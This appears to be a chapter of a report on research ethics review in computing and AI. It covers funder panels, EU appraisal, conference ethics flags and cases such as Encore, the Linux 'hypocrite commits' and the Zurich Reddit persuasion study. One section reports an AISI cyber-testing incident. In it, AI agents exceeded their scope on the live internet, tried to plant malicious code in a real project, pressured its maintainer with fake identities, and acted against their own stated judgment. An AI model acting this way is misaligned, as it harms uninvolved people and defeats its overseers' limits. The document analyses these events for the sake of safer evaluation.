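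Self-reports like these cannot show that the projects became less harmful. The researchers were judging a process that controlled their funding, at a university where they would probably apply again. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied to the programme because of the ethics process. There was no comparison group of similar projects without the review. A stronger test would check, two or three years later, whether the published papers and released models matched the commitments in the statements. The planned annual look at each project, as part of its grant report, could supply some of the evidence.

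#### Five years on

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of the AI institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequities in 60%, privacy in 45% and errors by the tool itself in 34%. These figures show what applicants and panellists worried about, but not how often the harm followed.

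One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the example risks now included in the statement form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

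Early review could work here because the danger lay in the tool's purpose, which anyone reading the proposal with misuse in mind could see without experimental results. The depression model is similar, since the employer's interest in it is obvious from the first page. Early review is much less useful when an unexpected danger turns up in the data.

Stanford HAI wants the National Science Foundation to adopt something similar, by asking applicants about possible harms as well as benefits and adding one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. Funders now ask mainly about benefits, which Prunkl and colleagues think gives applicants little reason to mention harm. One person interviewed by Do and colleagues said researchers usually present their impact positively because they want the money.

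### Ethics appraisal in the European Union

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, reviews ethics on a much larger scale. All applicants fill in a table of ethics issues, with headings such as humans, personal data, animals, work outside the EU and artificial intelligence, plus a question about misuse of the results. Applicants who tick a box must explain how they will deal with the issue, usually within 5,000 characters. The programme's regulation requires them to cover all foreseeable issues in the project's objective, implementation and "likely impact" (Fernandez-Ranada, *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, 2026), part of which an American board would have to ignore.

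Independent experts screen proposals around the time of the scientific evaluation and refer those with serious or complex issues for a fuller assessment before anyone signs a grant agreement. The European Commission counts an issue as serious or complex if, for example, the research could violate fundamental rights or significantly harm the public, or if there are grave doubts that the researchers can control the risks. The depression project would probably qualify, since Fernandez-Ranada's examples include profiling people by crawling the web and analyzing social networks.

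At least four outside experts assess the proposal. They can clear it, attach conditions or ask for more information, but they can declare it unacceptable only after a second assessment. Research that terrorists or weapon-makers could adapt goes to a separate security screening, while the ethics experts review surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties.

The Commission can return to a project after it has paid for it. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes three levels of scrutiny:

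- **Ethics check.** A Commission officer examines the project's documents, sometimes with outside help.
- **Ethics review.** A panel of independent experts examines the project in depth and may visit the institution.
- **Ethics audit.** The Commission can order one after a substantial breach of ethics principles, research integrity or the law.

If a project has not complied, the Commission can amend the grant agreement or, in severe cases, cut or end the grant. Researchers must also report substantial new ethics issues as they arise, so a project that moved from public posts to a closed forum would have to tell its funder. Some projects must also appoint an outside ethics adviser who reports to the Commission.

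*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examines this kind of review for 8,482 proposals selected under two of the previous programme's main funding schemes between 2016 and 2019. The experts cleared 42% of them outright or found no ethics issues, and cleared the other 58% only with conditions. In that second group, applicants had identified about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts about 18,300.

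That is weaker evidence of poor foresight by the applicants than it seems, for two reasons. First, Buljan and colleagues compared the lists only for proposals that the experts had cleared with conditions, where applicants were most likely to have missed something. Second, the largest gaps concerned work outside the EU, and the environment, health and safety, while applicants did relatively better on human participants, animals and personal data. Much of what they missed may therefore have come from not knowing the rules, which a good research office can fix, rather than from failing to imagine what might go wrong.

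Most of the conditions fell due after the grant agreement. This was true of over 99% of them for the two kinds of fellowship and training grant in the study, compared with 26% for the European Research Council's grants. Refusals on ethical grounds were very rare. In practice, the European review attaches tasks to projects that will go ahead, and its value depends on whether anybody checks that the researchers have done them.

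### How well researchers foresee consequences

Early review depends on researchers to describe the risks of their own work, and most computer scientists seem to have had little practice at this. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers at ten North American institutions whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. All 20 said considering unintended consequences was important, but none did it proactively. They did it when something required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

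Eighteen of the 20 researchers had already seen their work have unintended consequences after they tested or deployed it. One team put a demonstration of its system online, expecting hardly anyone to try it, and members of the public tested it with more than a million inputs meant to make it misbehave. Another researcher changed topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of her project.

Some researchers did not consider possible harms in advance because they assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would bother to misuse a research prototype. Others had no method for doing so, or no time because of the pressure to publish. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors, one of whom had turned down an idea at the start because it might have negative uses. This kind of early review takes little effort, but it depends entirely on the supervisor's judgment.

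Do and colleagues asked about researchers' habits, so their interviews don't show whether researchers would foresee more if they tried. Later work has begun to test this. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed a form for assessing a project's impact, with help from 25 researchers in private companies and 16 people experienced with such assessments. Then 15 research interns at one large technology company used it on their own projects for a week.

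The form took 81 minutes on average, and most people who filled it in rated it highly for helping them identify negative effects. One intern had believed that a tool for blind people could have no negative impact, but found consequences that had never come up before and planned to change the design. The form was much less useful to a theorist of reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding it), who spent 25 minutes on it and found that most questions about impact did not apply.

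All 15 interns would recommend the form to other researchers, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. Several found it too long, and one would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting. These responses support Stanford's decision to make the exercise a condition of funding. But Deng and colleagues had no comparison group, and interns have less to lose than permanent staff.

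Some of Do's co-authors later helped set up PEACE, a programme that supports computing researchers with case studies of past harm and a report that they update as their projects develop. Its organisers wrote in *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (2023) that they did not yet know whether it would work.

So there is reasonable evidence that a prompt or a panel brings up more risks than researchers name on their own. There is much less evidence on whether these are the right risks. None of these studies followed projects long enough to compare the predicted risks with what happened, so they can't be used to estimate *a*, the share of harmful projects that early review catches in the model above.

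### The case against reviewing first

#### Speculation and delay

An imaginative reviewer can think of a harmful use for almost any result. If that were enough to stop a project, early review would mostly stop harmless projects, because harmful ones are rare. The American rule on long-range effects avoids this problem by excluding those effects from ethics review altogether.

The Stanford panel almost never stops a project over a speculative worry. Researchers respond to the worry with a page of writing and perhaps an exchange of emails. The panel once asked a sea-level researcher how the team would share its findings with indigenous communities near the ice. The researcher explained that communities close to an ice sheet are not exposed to more sea-level rise than others, and the panel dropped the question. But the panel supported all 41 proposals, so it has not shown that it could stop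 a bad one, and its defenders can't easily claim both that it is harmless to good research and that it is a serious barrier to dangerous research. The better defence is that most harmful projects at this stage need to be changed more than they need to be stopped.

#### Permission to inquire

Some critics object to the principle of asking permission. The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that American officials designed their rules with medical experiments in mind and then imposed them on the social sciences, without good evidence that interviews and surveys did much harm. The law professor Carl Schneider attacked the whole system in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that boards act as censors because scholars need their approval before they may ask people questions, and that society loses more from the research they delay or discourage than it gains from the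 harm they prevent.

The usual reply is that a later review cannot give people the chance to consent beforehand. This argument is strong for drug trials and for reading private messages, but weak for interviews with adults who can decline to answer. The exemptions exist partly to make that distinction, although someone at the university usually has to confirm that a study is exempt.

Schneider's objection would be stronger if boards also judged long-range effects. At present a board is not supposed to refuse a study because its members fear what the public will conclude from it. If it could, protecting participants would be much harder to separate from controlling ideas. This seems to me the best argument for keeping the exclusion, and for having a separate body with a weaker power review societal effects, as Stanford did. A funder that refuses money leaves the researchers free to look for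 it elsewhere, though that freedom helps less in fields where one funder pays for nearly everything.

#### Expertise

Reviewers may also not understand the work. Stanford addresses this by pairing a panellist from the project's broad field with one from outside it, and the EU by consulting outside experts. Neither approach solves the harder problem of judging how large a risk is. One medical researcher complained that the ESR raised ethical issues without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them. In the toxicity case, the researchers had to seek advice outside the university, and the people they asked in government and industry had no adequate answer either.

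#### Drift after approval

Researchers can change an approved plan without telling the reviewers. Amendments, expiry dates and the EU's checks are meant to catch this, but apart from the occasional visit or audit, they depend on researchers reporting their own changes. Some approved studies have ended in public outcry even when the researchers roughly followed their plans.

In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that advance review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, so that ethics seems finished once they have approval. They would keep advance review and add a second review afterwards. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees similarly complained that ethics statements lead researchers to think about consequences while writing rather than while designing a study.

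The two problems need different remedies. Requiring researchers to report changes helps with drift, but it doesn't help when a team sees ethics as paperwork, and it may give that team more forms to fill in.

#### Work outside the funder's reach

The Stanford review covers only the grant programmes that take part in it, and the EU's appraisal covers only projects the EU funds. The federal rules on ethics boards apply mostly to government-funded research. A company that pays for its own AI research can avoid all three, and companies do much of the research on generative AI.

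Company researchers have their own reasons to stay quiet. Deng and colleagues found that they feel pressure to move fast, often cannot see or control how product teams will use their results, and may put their jobs at risk by raising harms that conflict with the company's interests. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy the Stanford model by making review a condition of something else researchers need, such as permission to hire an intern, but a company can drop that condition whenever it becomes inconvenient. Deng and colleagues want outside checks on these assessments, including from the communities that the research affects, and suggest that policymakers could make them part of formal regulation.

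## Harm done while the research is under way

Ethics boards in the US have to ignore long-range effects, but they are responsible for reviewing harm done while the research is under way. This harm most needs review in advance, because a conference that reads the paper afterwards can prevent almost none of it. Yet researchers have exposed people to harm without their consent, sometimes after describing the plan to a board that raised no objection.

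### Encore and the borrowed browsers

A researcher in Atlanta cannot easily find out which websites a browser in Tehran fails to load. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, got round this with a short script that cooperating website owners added to their pages. When somebody opened a page, the script made their browser request something from another site that a government might block, then reported whether the request had worked. Visitors saw none of this, and nobody asked their permission. At least 17 site operators installed the script, according to Macnish and van der Ham (2020), in *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice*. It gathered 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China, Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

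To anyone watching the network, the request looked like the visitor's own. Macnish and van der Ham point out that in many of these countries a visit to a banned site can draw the attention of the security services, and that some visitors may have been dissidents. Nobody is known to have been harmed because of an Encore request. But a visitor who got into trouble would have had no reason to connect it with an unrelated web page, and the researchers did not know who the visitors were.

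Burnett and Feamster sought advice from the ethics boards of two American universities, which declined to review the project formally on the grounds that it collected no personally identifiable information and was not human subjects research. They also consulted specialists at the Oxford Internet Institute, the Berkman Center and Citizen Lab. After such conversations, the team cut its list of target sites to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, as Matthew Salganik recounts in *Bit by Bit*, a book on social research in the digital age. Ordinary web pages routinely make browsers contact those three sites, so an extra request would stand out less. This informal review seems to have protected visitors more than any other review Encore went through.

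The researchers did not seek consent. They argued that explaining the technique in many languages would have shrunk the study drastically and left the measurement of censorship to activists who put themselves in danger. They also argued that consent never lowers a visitor's risk and may raise it, because someone who has agreed can no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. They added that trackers and malware already make browsers contact all sorts of sites, which gives everyone some deniability. Macnish and van der Ham reply that medical researchers routinely explain complicated risks across languages, and that security services in totalitarian states may not accept malware as an excuse.

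The point about deniability is the hardest to dismiss, since ignorance might protect somebody under interrogation. But it doesn't settle who should choose whether a user takes part. John Byers, a member of the conference committee that handled the paper, reported that his colleagues and the respondents to a separate survey agreed that most users for whom censorship is a concern would probably have refused. If they were right, the study worked in countries with censorship only because nobody asked users for consent.

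The paper went to SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, in 2015. Under SIGCOMM's published rules, the programme committee (the researchers who choose the papers) would have rejected it unread if the authors had not consulted their boards, or if the boards had found it unethical. The authors had consulted their boards, which declined to review the work. The committee counted this as not objecting, so the refusal to review had the same effect as an approval.

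The committee accepted the paper and printed a statement above it, which SIGCOMM had never done before. In the statement, the committee praised the technical contribution, endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and proposed that future guidelines should bar experiments carrying "an appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent". If the script was still running on those sites when the paper arrived, the committee could also have protected later visitors by making acceptance depend on switching it off, but the statement contains no such condition.

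### Flawed patches for Linux

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, by emailing a patch. A maintainer responsible for that part of the code reads the patch and decides whether to include it. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past this check. Using false names, they sent a handful of patches in which a small, genuine repair hid a new weakness, and called them "hypocrite commits". They planned to reveal the flaw after a maintainer approved a patch by email but before it entered the code. None of the flawed patches reached the kernel.

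*Ethics in Computer Security Research* recounts that the researchers ran the experiment without approval from their ethics board. They contacted the board only because someone advised them to during peer review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences. The board then ruled that the study was not human subjects research. Wu and Lu posted a clarification online in December 2020, after the conference had accepted the paper and critics had noticed the work. They explained that they had not applied for approval at the start because they did not think of the study as human research.

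The maintainers were upset. In April 2021 more faulty patches arrived from a member of the same research group, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, suspected a second experiment. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool. Kroah-Hartman announced a ban on contributions from the University of Minnesota, and maintainers rechecked more than 400 older patches from people there, most of which turned out to be sound. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and within a week of the ban the authors withdrew their paper. They explained in a letter that they should have worked with the kernel community before running the study, and that they did not want a paper with flawed methods to stand as a model for others.

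The paper was withdrawn because the subjects of the experiment objected, after both the board and the conference had let it through. By then the harm was mostly wasted hours and lost trust, which the withdrawal did not undo.

An earlier visit to the ethics board probably would not have helped. The board gave its answer after the experiment was finished, and it is hard to see why it would have been stricter about a plan. Consulting someone who could speak for the project might have helped more. Companies do this when they test their staff with fake phishing emails. Management agrees to the test, and the staff do not know when it is coming. The kernel's senior maintainers could have agreed to something similar, restricted which parts of the code the researchers touched, and been ready to stop a bad patch. They could also have refused. The arrangement isn't perfect, because the people giving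 permission may themselves review patches, and a volunteer who answers to nobody may not accept their right to give permission.

### Why the boards saw no subjects

The boards in these two cases had some grounds for their answers, because the federal definition of a human subject depends on researchers obtaining information *about* a person. Encore produced information about networks, and Wu and Lu described theirs as a study of the patching process. Narayanan and Zevenbergen examined Encore in detail in *No Encore for Encore* and concluded that it did not have human subjects under the standard definition. They also thought its benefits were significant.

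Macnish and van der Ham find the boards' answer surprising. They write that research on human subjects includes more than research that collects personal information, and the experiments of the doctors tried at Nuremberg are an example. The disagreement is about whether counting as human subjects research should depend on what researchers learn about people or on what they do to them. The visitor in Tehran is part of the measuring equipment on the first view, but on the second she is the person the study puts most at risk.

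Moving a review earlier therefore achieves little by itself. A board that asks whether a study has human subjects will give the same answer before the study as after it, and nobody will weigh the danger to the visitors or the maintainers either time.

Both studies came after the Menlo Report of 2012 had given computing researchers a better question to ask. The report adapted the Belmont principles to research on information technology and told researchers to respect people "who are not targets of research yet are impacted". It was not binding, and the US Department of Homeland Security has since archived it without naming a replacement. Authors still rely on the boards. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* examined all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024 and found that their ethics reporting concentrated on board approval, human participants and the responsible disclosure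 of vulnerabilities, and lacked discussion that balanced harms against benefits.

If the definition of a subject were widened to include everyone a study affects, every scan of the internet would have millions of subjects, and researchers could not get consent from them all. A board could still weigh the risks without requiring everyone's consent, by asking who might be hurt, how badly, and what the team will do about it. Encore's informal advisers did roughly this, and their advice led to a shorter list of websites.

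### Advice that nobody had to follow

The University of Zurich's ethics board recognised who was at risk in a study of how persuasive AI models are, but this made little difference. For about four months from November 2024, Zurich researchers used AI models to write replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The team's accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to infer the poster's age, sex, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored. The forum's members did not know that AI was writing the comments, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

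The board had considered the plan in April 2024, before any comment appeared. By the university's account, it warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules in full. Such advice was not binding in Zurich, and the researchers went ahead without telling the members and broke the forum's rule.

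The team had a case for not telling people that some comments came from AI. They read each comment before posting it to screen out harmful ones, and people who know that they may be arguing with a machine probably argue differently. But psychologists often handle that second problem by recruiting people who agree to join a study without being told exactly what it tests. Volunteers could have agreed to a month of debate in which some replies might come from AI, though the results would have been somewhat less realistic.

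The forum's moderators learned of the experiment after it had ended, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and said they would have refused if the team had asked. They complained that the researchers had moved from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the board. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them. The researchers decided not to publish.

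In this case the early review found the right problem, but the board had no way to act on it. Nobody could post undisclosed AI comments without breaking the forum's rules, so the experiment could not have run in that form if the board's third piece of advice had been binding. If the researchers had been required to report changes, they would also have had to take the personalisation back to the board, as they would for an amended study under the American rules. The moderators could have stopped the study with one email, because the permission was partly theirs to give.

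### A test plan with no people in it

Research can also harm outsiders when researchers don't intend to involve anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In its tests, an agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself, tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In July 2026 AISI ran such tests 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model that its developer Anthropic offers only by invitation, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

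The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. But research had once again led an open-source maintainer to spend time fending off a stranger acting in bad faith, this time without the researchers' knowledge. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving its systems, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

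#### What a reviewer could have seen on paper

Much of the danger came from the plan. AISI had given the agents open internet access, as was its standard practice, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or set up monitoring of the runs as they happened. A reviewer with no technical training could have asked how badly an agent with that access could harm outsiders, and who would notice.

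AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Rules that require a new approval when a study plan changes would not have helped, because the plan had hardly changed, even though the agent carrying it out had. There was also a recent warning, since OpenAI had disclosed a comparable incident on 21 July, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. Four days gave a committee very little time to respond, but one person with the authority to pause the test could have done so.

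Other causes would not have shown up in any review of the plan. In a number of runs, a misconfigured task prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI also did not anticipate behaviour this severe. In separate incidents Anthropic described, testers told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A committee reviewing that test would have read, correctly, that the designers intended a closed network, but finding the error required checking the actual connection.

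#### Whether instructions or questions would have been enough

Explicitly telling the agent what was off limits would probably have prevented most of the trouble. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own follow-up, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They started from the summary of earlier work that the agent relies on during long tasks, and edited that summary. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples, which is still too many for a test on the live internet. They note that such limits usually appear in the task instructions, where the result might differ.

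A reviewer who relied on questioning the model beforehand would have approved the test with false confidence. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued anyway when the task resumed. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions, to a lesser extent, in five of the other six models they compared.

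A rehearsal looks more promising. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. If runs were independent, ten rehearsals with somebody reading every transcript would have had roughly a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. The actual runs were not quite independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Rehearsals would also have to run on a closed or simulated network, and newer models increasingly identify simulations in their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as fake. Otherwise evaluators could easily dismiss the problems a rehearsal reveals.

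AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, monitoring during runs, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI (2026) also holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is close to Collingridge's advice about choices that stay easy to reverse, and it suits reviewers because they can ask what the model can reach instead of predicting how an unfamiliar model will behave. However, restricting internet access makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers have it.

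### Reject, publish, or publish with a note

After the harm is done, a conference or journal still has to decide whether to publish the paper. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of the security research community about the purpose of ethics procedures at conferences. One of the main goals they identified was to keep unethical work from being published.

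The main reason to reject a paper after the harm is done is to deter the next team, which could otherwise cite the published study as a precedent. Publication also teaches others the method, which was one of the concerns in the Minnesota withdrawal letter. But rejection wastes whatever was learned by putting people at risk. Conferences also normally keep rejections confidential, so nobody outside the committee learns what it considered unacceptable. Publishing a short anonymised account of each ethical rejection would solve that problem with little effort.

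The argument for simply publishing a harmful study, that the harm is over and the knowledge is still useful, applies to every completed study, however bad. The University of Zurich argued along these lines when the moderators asked it to block the Reddit paper, saying that suppression would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings.

A note is meant to preserve the knowledge while still stating the objection. SIGCOMM's committee had reason to choose one because the field had no widely accepted rules for experiments on censorship, and Burnett and Feamster had met the only rule the conference had published. Rejection would have punished them for breaking a standard that nobody had set. But their paper was still published like any other, and a reader who finds Encore in another paper's reference list will not see the note. Proposed guidelines also bind no one until a call for papers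 adopts them. Conferences later tightened their policies, but Hantke and colleagues name both Encore and the hypocrite commits among the controversies behind the change, so it is hard to say how much the note contributed.

Fair notice seems the best basis for choosing between rejecting a paper and publishing it with a note. If a conference had told authors in advance that it would not accept a certain kind of experiment, rejection is justified, and anything milder makes the rule look optional. If it had not, a note is fairer, but only the first time. A committee that printed SIGCOMM's statement again today over a similar study would be warning people who had already had more than ten years of warnings.

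No venue had to decide whether to publish the Zurich study, because the researchers dropped the paper themselves. But their draft had already circulated, and people still quote its claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. No peer reviewer has checked how the team arrived at that figure.

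## Review at submission: how conferences do it and what it changes

The committees that handled Encore and the hypocrite commits dealt with each problem as it arrived. In 2018, twelve computer scientists proposed a routine for every paper. Their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, archived 2021), asked peer reviewers to insist that authors discuss the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits.

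Hecht and colleagues compared their field to doctors who publish a treatment's benefits but leave out its side effects. Under their proposed rule, researchers who automate a task would have to discuss, with evidence, the people who now do it for a living. Authors would have to cover only "reasonable" impacts. As a starting point, the group suggested any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. The plan needed no new committee, and reviewers in many fields could apply it immediately.

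Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to turn down harmful papers. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, they wanted grant reviewers to be very critical, because taxpayers should not have to pay for research that hurts them. If the project had already produced a paper, they would publish it, but they thought universities should consider the author's choice of projects when hiring and promoting.

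They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, and answered that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to paste the same "boilerplate" paragraph into every paper, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing. More ambitiously, they hoped that researchers who had to describe harms would start to design less harmful technology. They offered this as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence since then bears on it only indirectly.

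### A year of impact statements

Two years later, NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in every paper. The requirement lasted one year. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, which NeurIPS allowed if they had no particular application in view. The share was about a quarter in theory and optimisation, but 2% or less in applications and the social aspects of machine learning.

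Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, a measure they call crude. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements closely and found that some authors left out negative effects or said there were none. Bias came up in 24% of the sample and privacy in 19%, but labour, the subject of one of Hecht's main examples, came up in only 6%.

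A survey of authors helps to explain this. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3 had a 4,337-word statement, and some of its authors contributed mainly by analysing the model's risks. That work presumably began well before the submission deadline.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question on whether the authors have discussed potential negative effects on society. Other conferences have kept separate statements, and *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them. ISMIR, a conference on analysing music by computer, offered authors an optional extra page for the statement in 2024. Of its 133 papers, 37 used the page, and 29 of those discussed possible harms. NIME, a conference on new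 musical instruments, makes the statement compulsory. Of 50 NIME papers related to AI in 2024 and 2025, 49 had one, but many of these statements were a single paragraph on matters such as funding and consent.

NIME's instructions ask about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and these authors answered what they were asked. The NIME result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that requiring statements produces empty ones.

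Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music with AI, most of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of the 25 papers mentioned possible copyright infringement. At ISMIR, 13 of the 29 statements that discussed harms mentioned it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem. If so, authors may be least likely to write about the harms that would cost their employers the most.

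### From checklist to decision

An impact statement does not by itself lead anybody to examine the research, so conferences rely on ethics flags for that. The procedure in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook starts with the checklist. The depression team in the invented example could discuss the risk from employers anywhere in its paper, but a discussion in the main text would count toward the nine-page limit. Reviewers should reward rather than punish authors for being open about potential harms.

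Every ordinary reviewer then fills in a form with a section on ethical concerns. A reviewer who is sure of a major problem can report it directly. A reviewer who wants an expert's opinion ticks one or more of eight categories, such as "data privacy, copyright, and consent", and the paper goes to specialists. A flag means that the concern would justify rejection if it proved correct. Reviewers should not lower the paper's score while they wait for the specialists' answer.

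The specialists are volunteers. In its call for them, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. In its guidance, NeurIPS asks them to judge whether the flagged concerns are valid, look for others, and consider whether the authors' safeguards are sufficient, though these need not remove the risk completely.

The depression team would see the specialists' comments and could reply in writing, but it could not submit a revised paper yet. It might promise to remove the closed-forum messages from the dataset it plans to publish. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who manages the paper's review, would consider both the comments and the reply. The conference's programme chairs, not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but they rarely do. NeurIPS has invited researchers whose papers it rejected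 in this way to revise and resubmit, and has given them substantial guidance.

Instead of accepting or rejecting a paper outright, a conference can accept it conditionally, requiring the authors to make specified changes before it appears. This is probably the conference's best chance of changing anything, because the authors are close to publication and know what they must do to get it.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) organises the main language technology conferences, which share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a reason with every flag, because unnecessary flags take up reviewers' time and can delay good research. Ethics chairs discard mistaken flags and pass the rest to an ethics reviewer. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a missing ethics section does not by itself justify a full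 review.

People who had chaired ethics committees at computer security conferences told Hantke and colleagues that one or two committee members read a flagged paper and send the authors questions through the submission system. The committees only advise, and the programme chairs decide. CCS, one of the four leading security conferences, has no central ethics committee and leaves ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks.

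### What reviewers can see by then

Conference reviewers know which social media posts the depression team used, whereas a funding panel reading its proposal would know only that it planned to use such posts. Many ethical problems lie in details that a proposal would not contain. At NeurIPS in 2021, for example, organisers found papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

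ACL gives its ethics reviewers an example similar to the closed forum case. Researchers use false information to open an account on a website, copy private posts, and release them with the usernames still attached. In the sample review, the reviewer asks the authors to document any permission they had to copy and share the posts, and to explain how they will remove personal information before release. Asking about permission comes too late for people whose posts the team has already read, but removing personal information can still protect them from strangers.

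Reviewers at submission also have the study's measurements. A panel reviewing the project before the study could only guess whether the depression model would work on people who never mention their mood, but the paper would report how often it did. Authors can also upload code and data, so a reviewer with enough time could test some claims.

The release plan may be the most useful thing reviewers see, because the authors have not yet carried it out. In another of ACL's examples, a system could reveal that people are gay or transgender, or wrongly label them as such. The ethics reviewer sees no way to make the system safe and says the authors should promise not to release the model, data or code.

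Security conferences have the most practice with this. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product can usually reduce the danger by telling the manufacturer before telling everyone else. Cranor and colleagues reproduce the 2025 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which let authors submit before they have told the manufacturer, as long as the paper explains how they will handle the flaw. The symposium considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought that authors could often fix a missing disclosure during review, but that nobody could undo poor treatment of participants.

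Reviewers still depend on what the authors choose to write. One security researcher interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* thought a reviewer can tell only whether authors address the ethical issues in their paper, not whether they did the research ethically. If the depression team called its source "an online forum" and left out that the forum was closed, probably no reviewer would flag the paper.

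### How many papers reviewers flag, and how consistently

At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%, for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions and eventually published all eight. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

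In 2022, reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main NeurIPS programme. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them, and over 112 flags came without explanation. In the separate programme for datasets, the ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers and considered four of these serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

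At ICLR, another large AI conference, flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to Nishi and colleagues. ICLR also received far more papers over that period, so the increase does not show a tenfold change in how worrying the research was or how alert reviewers were.

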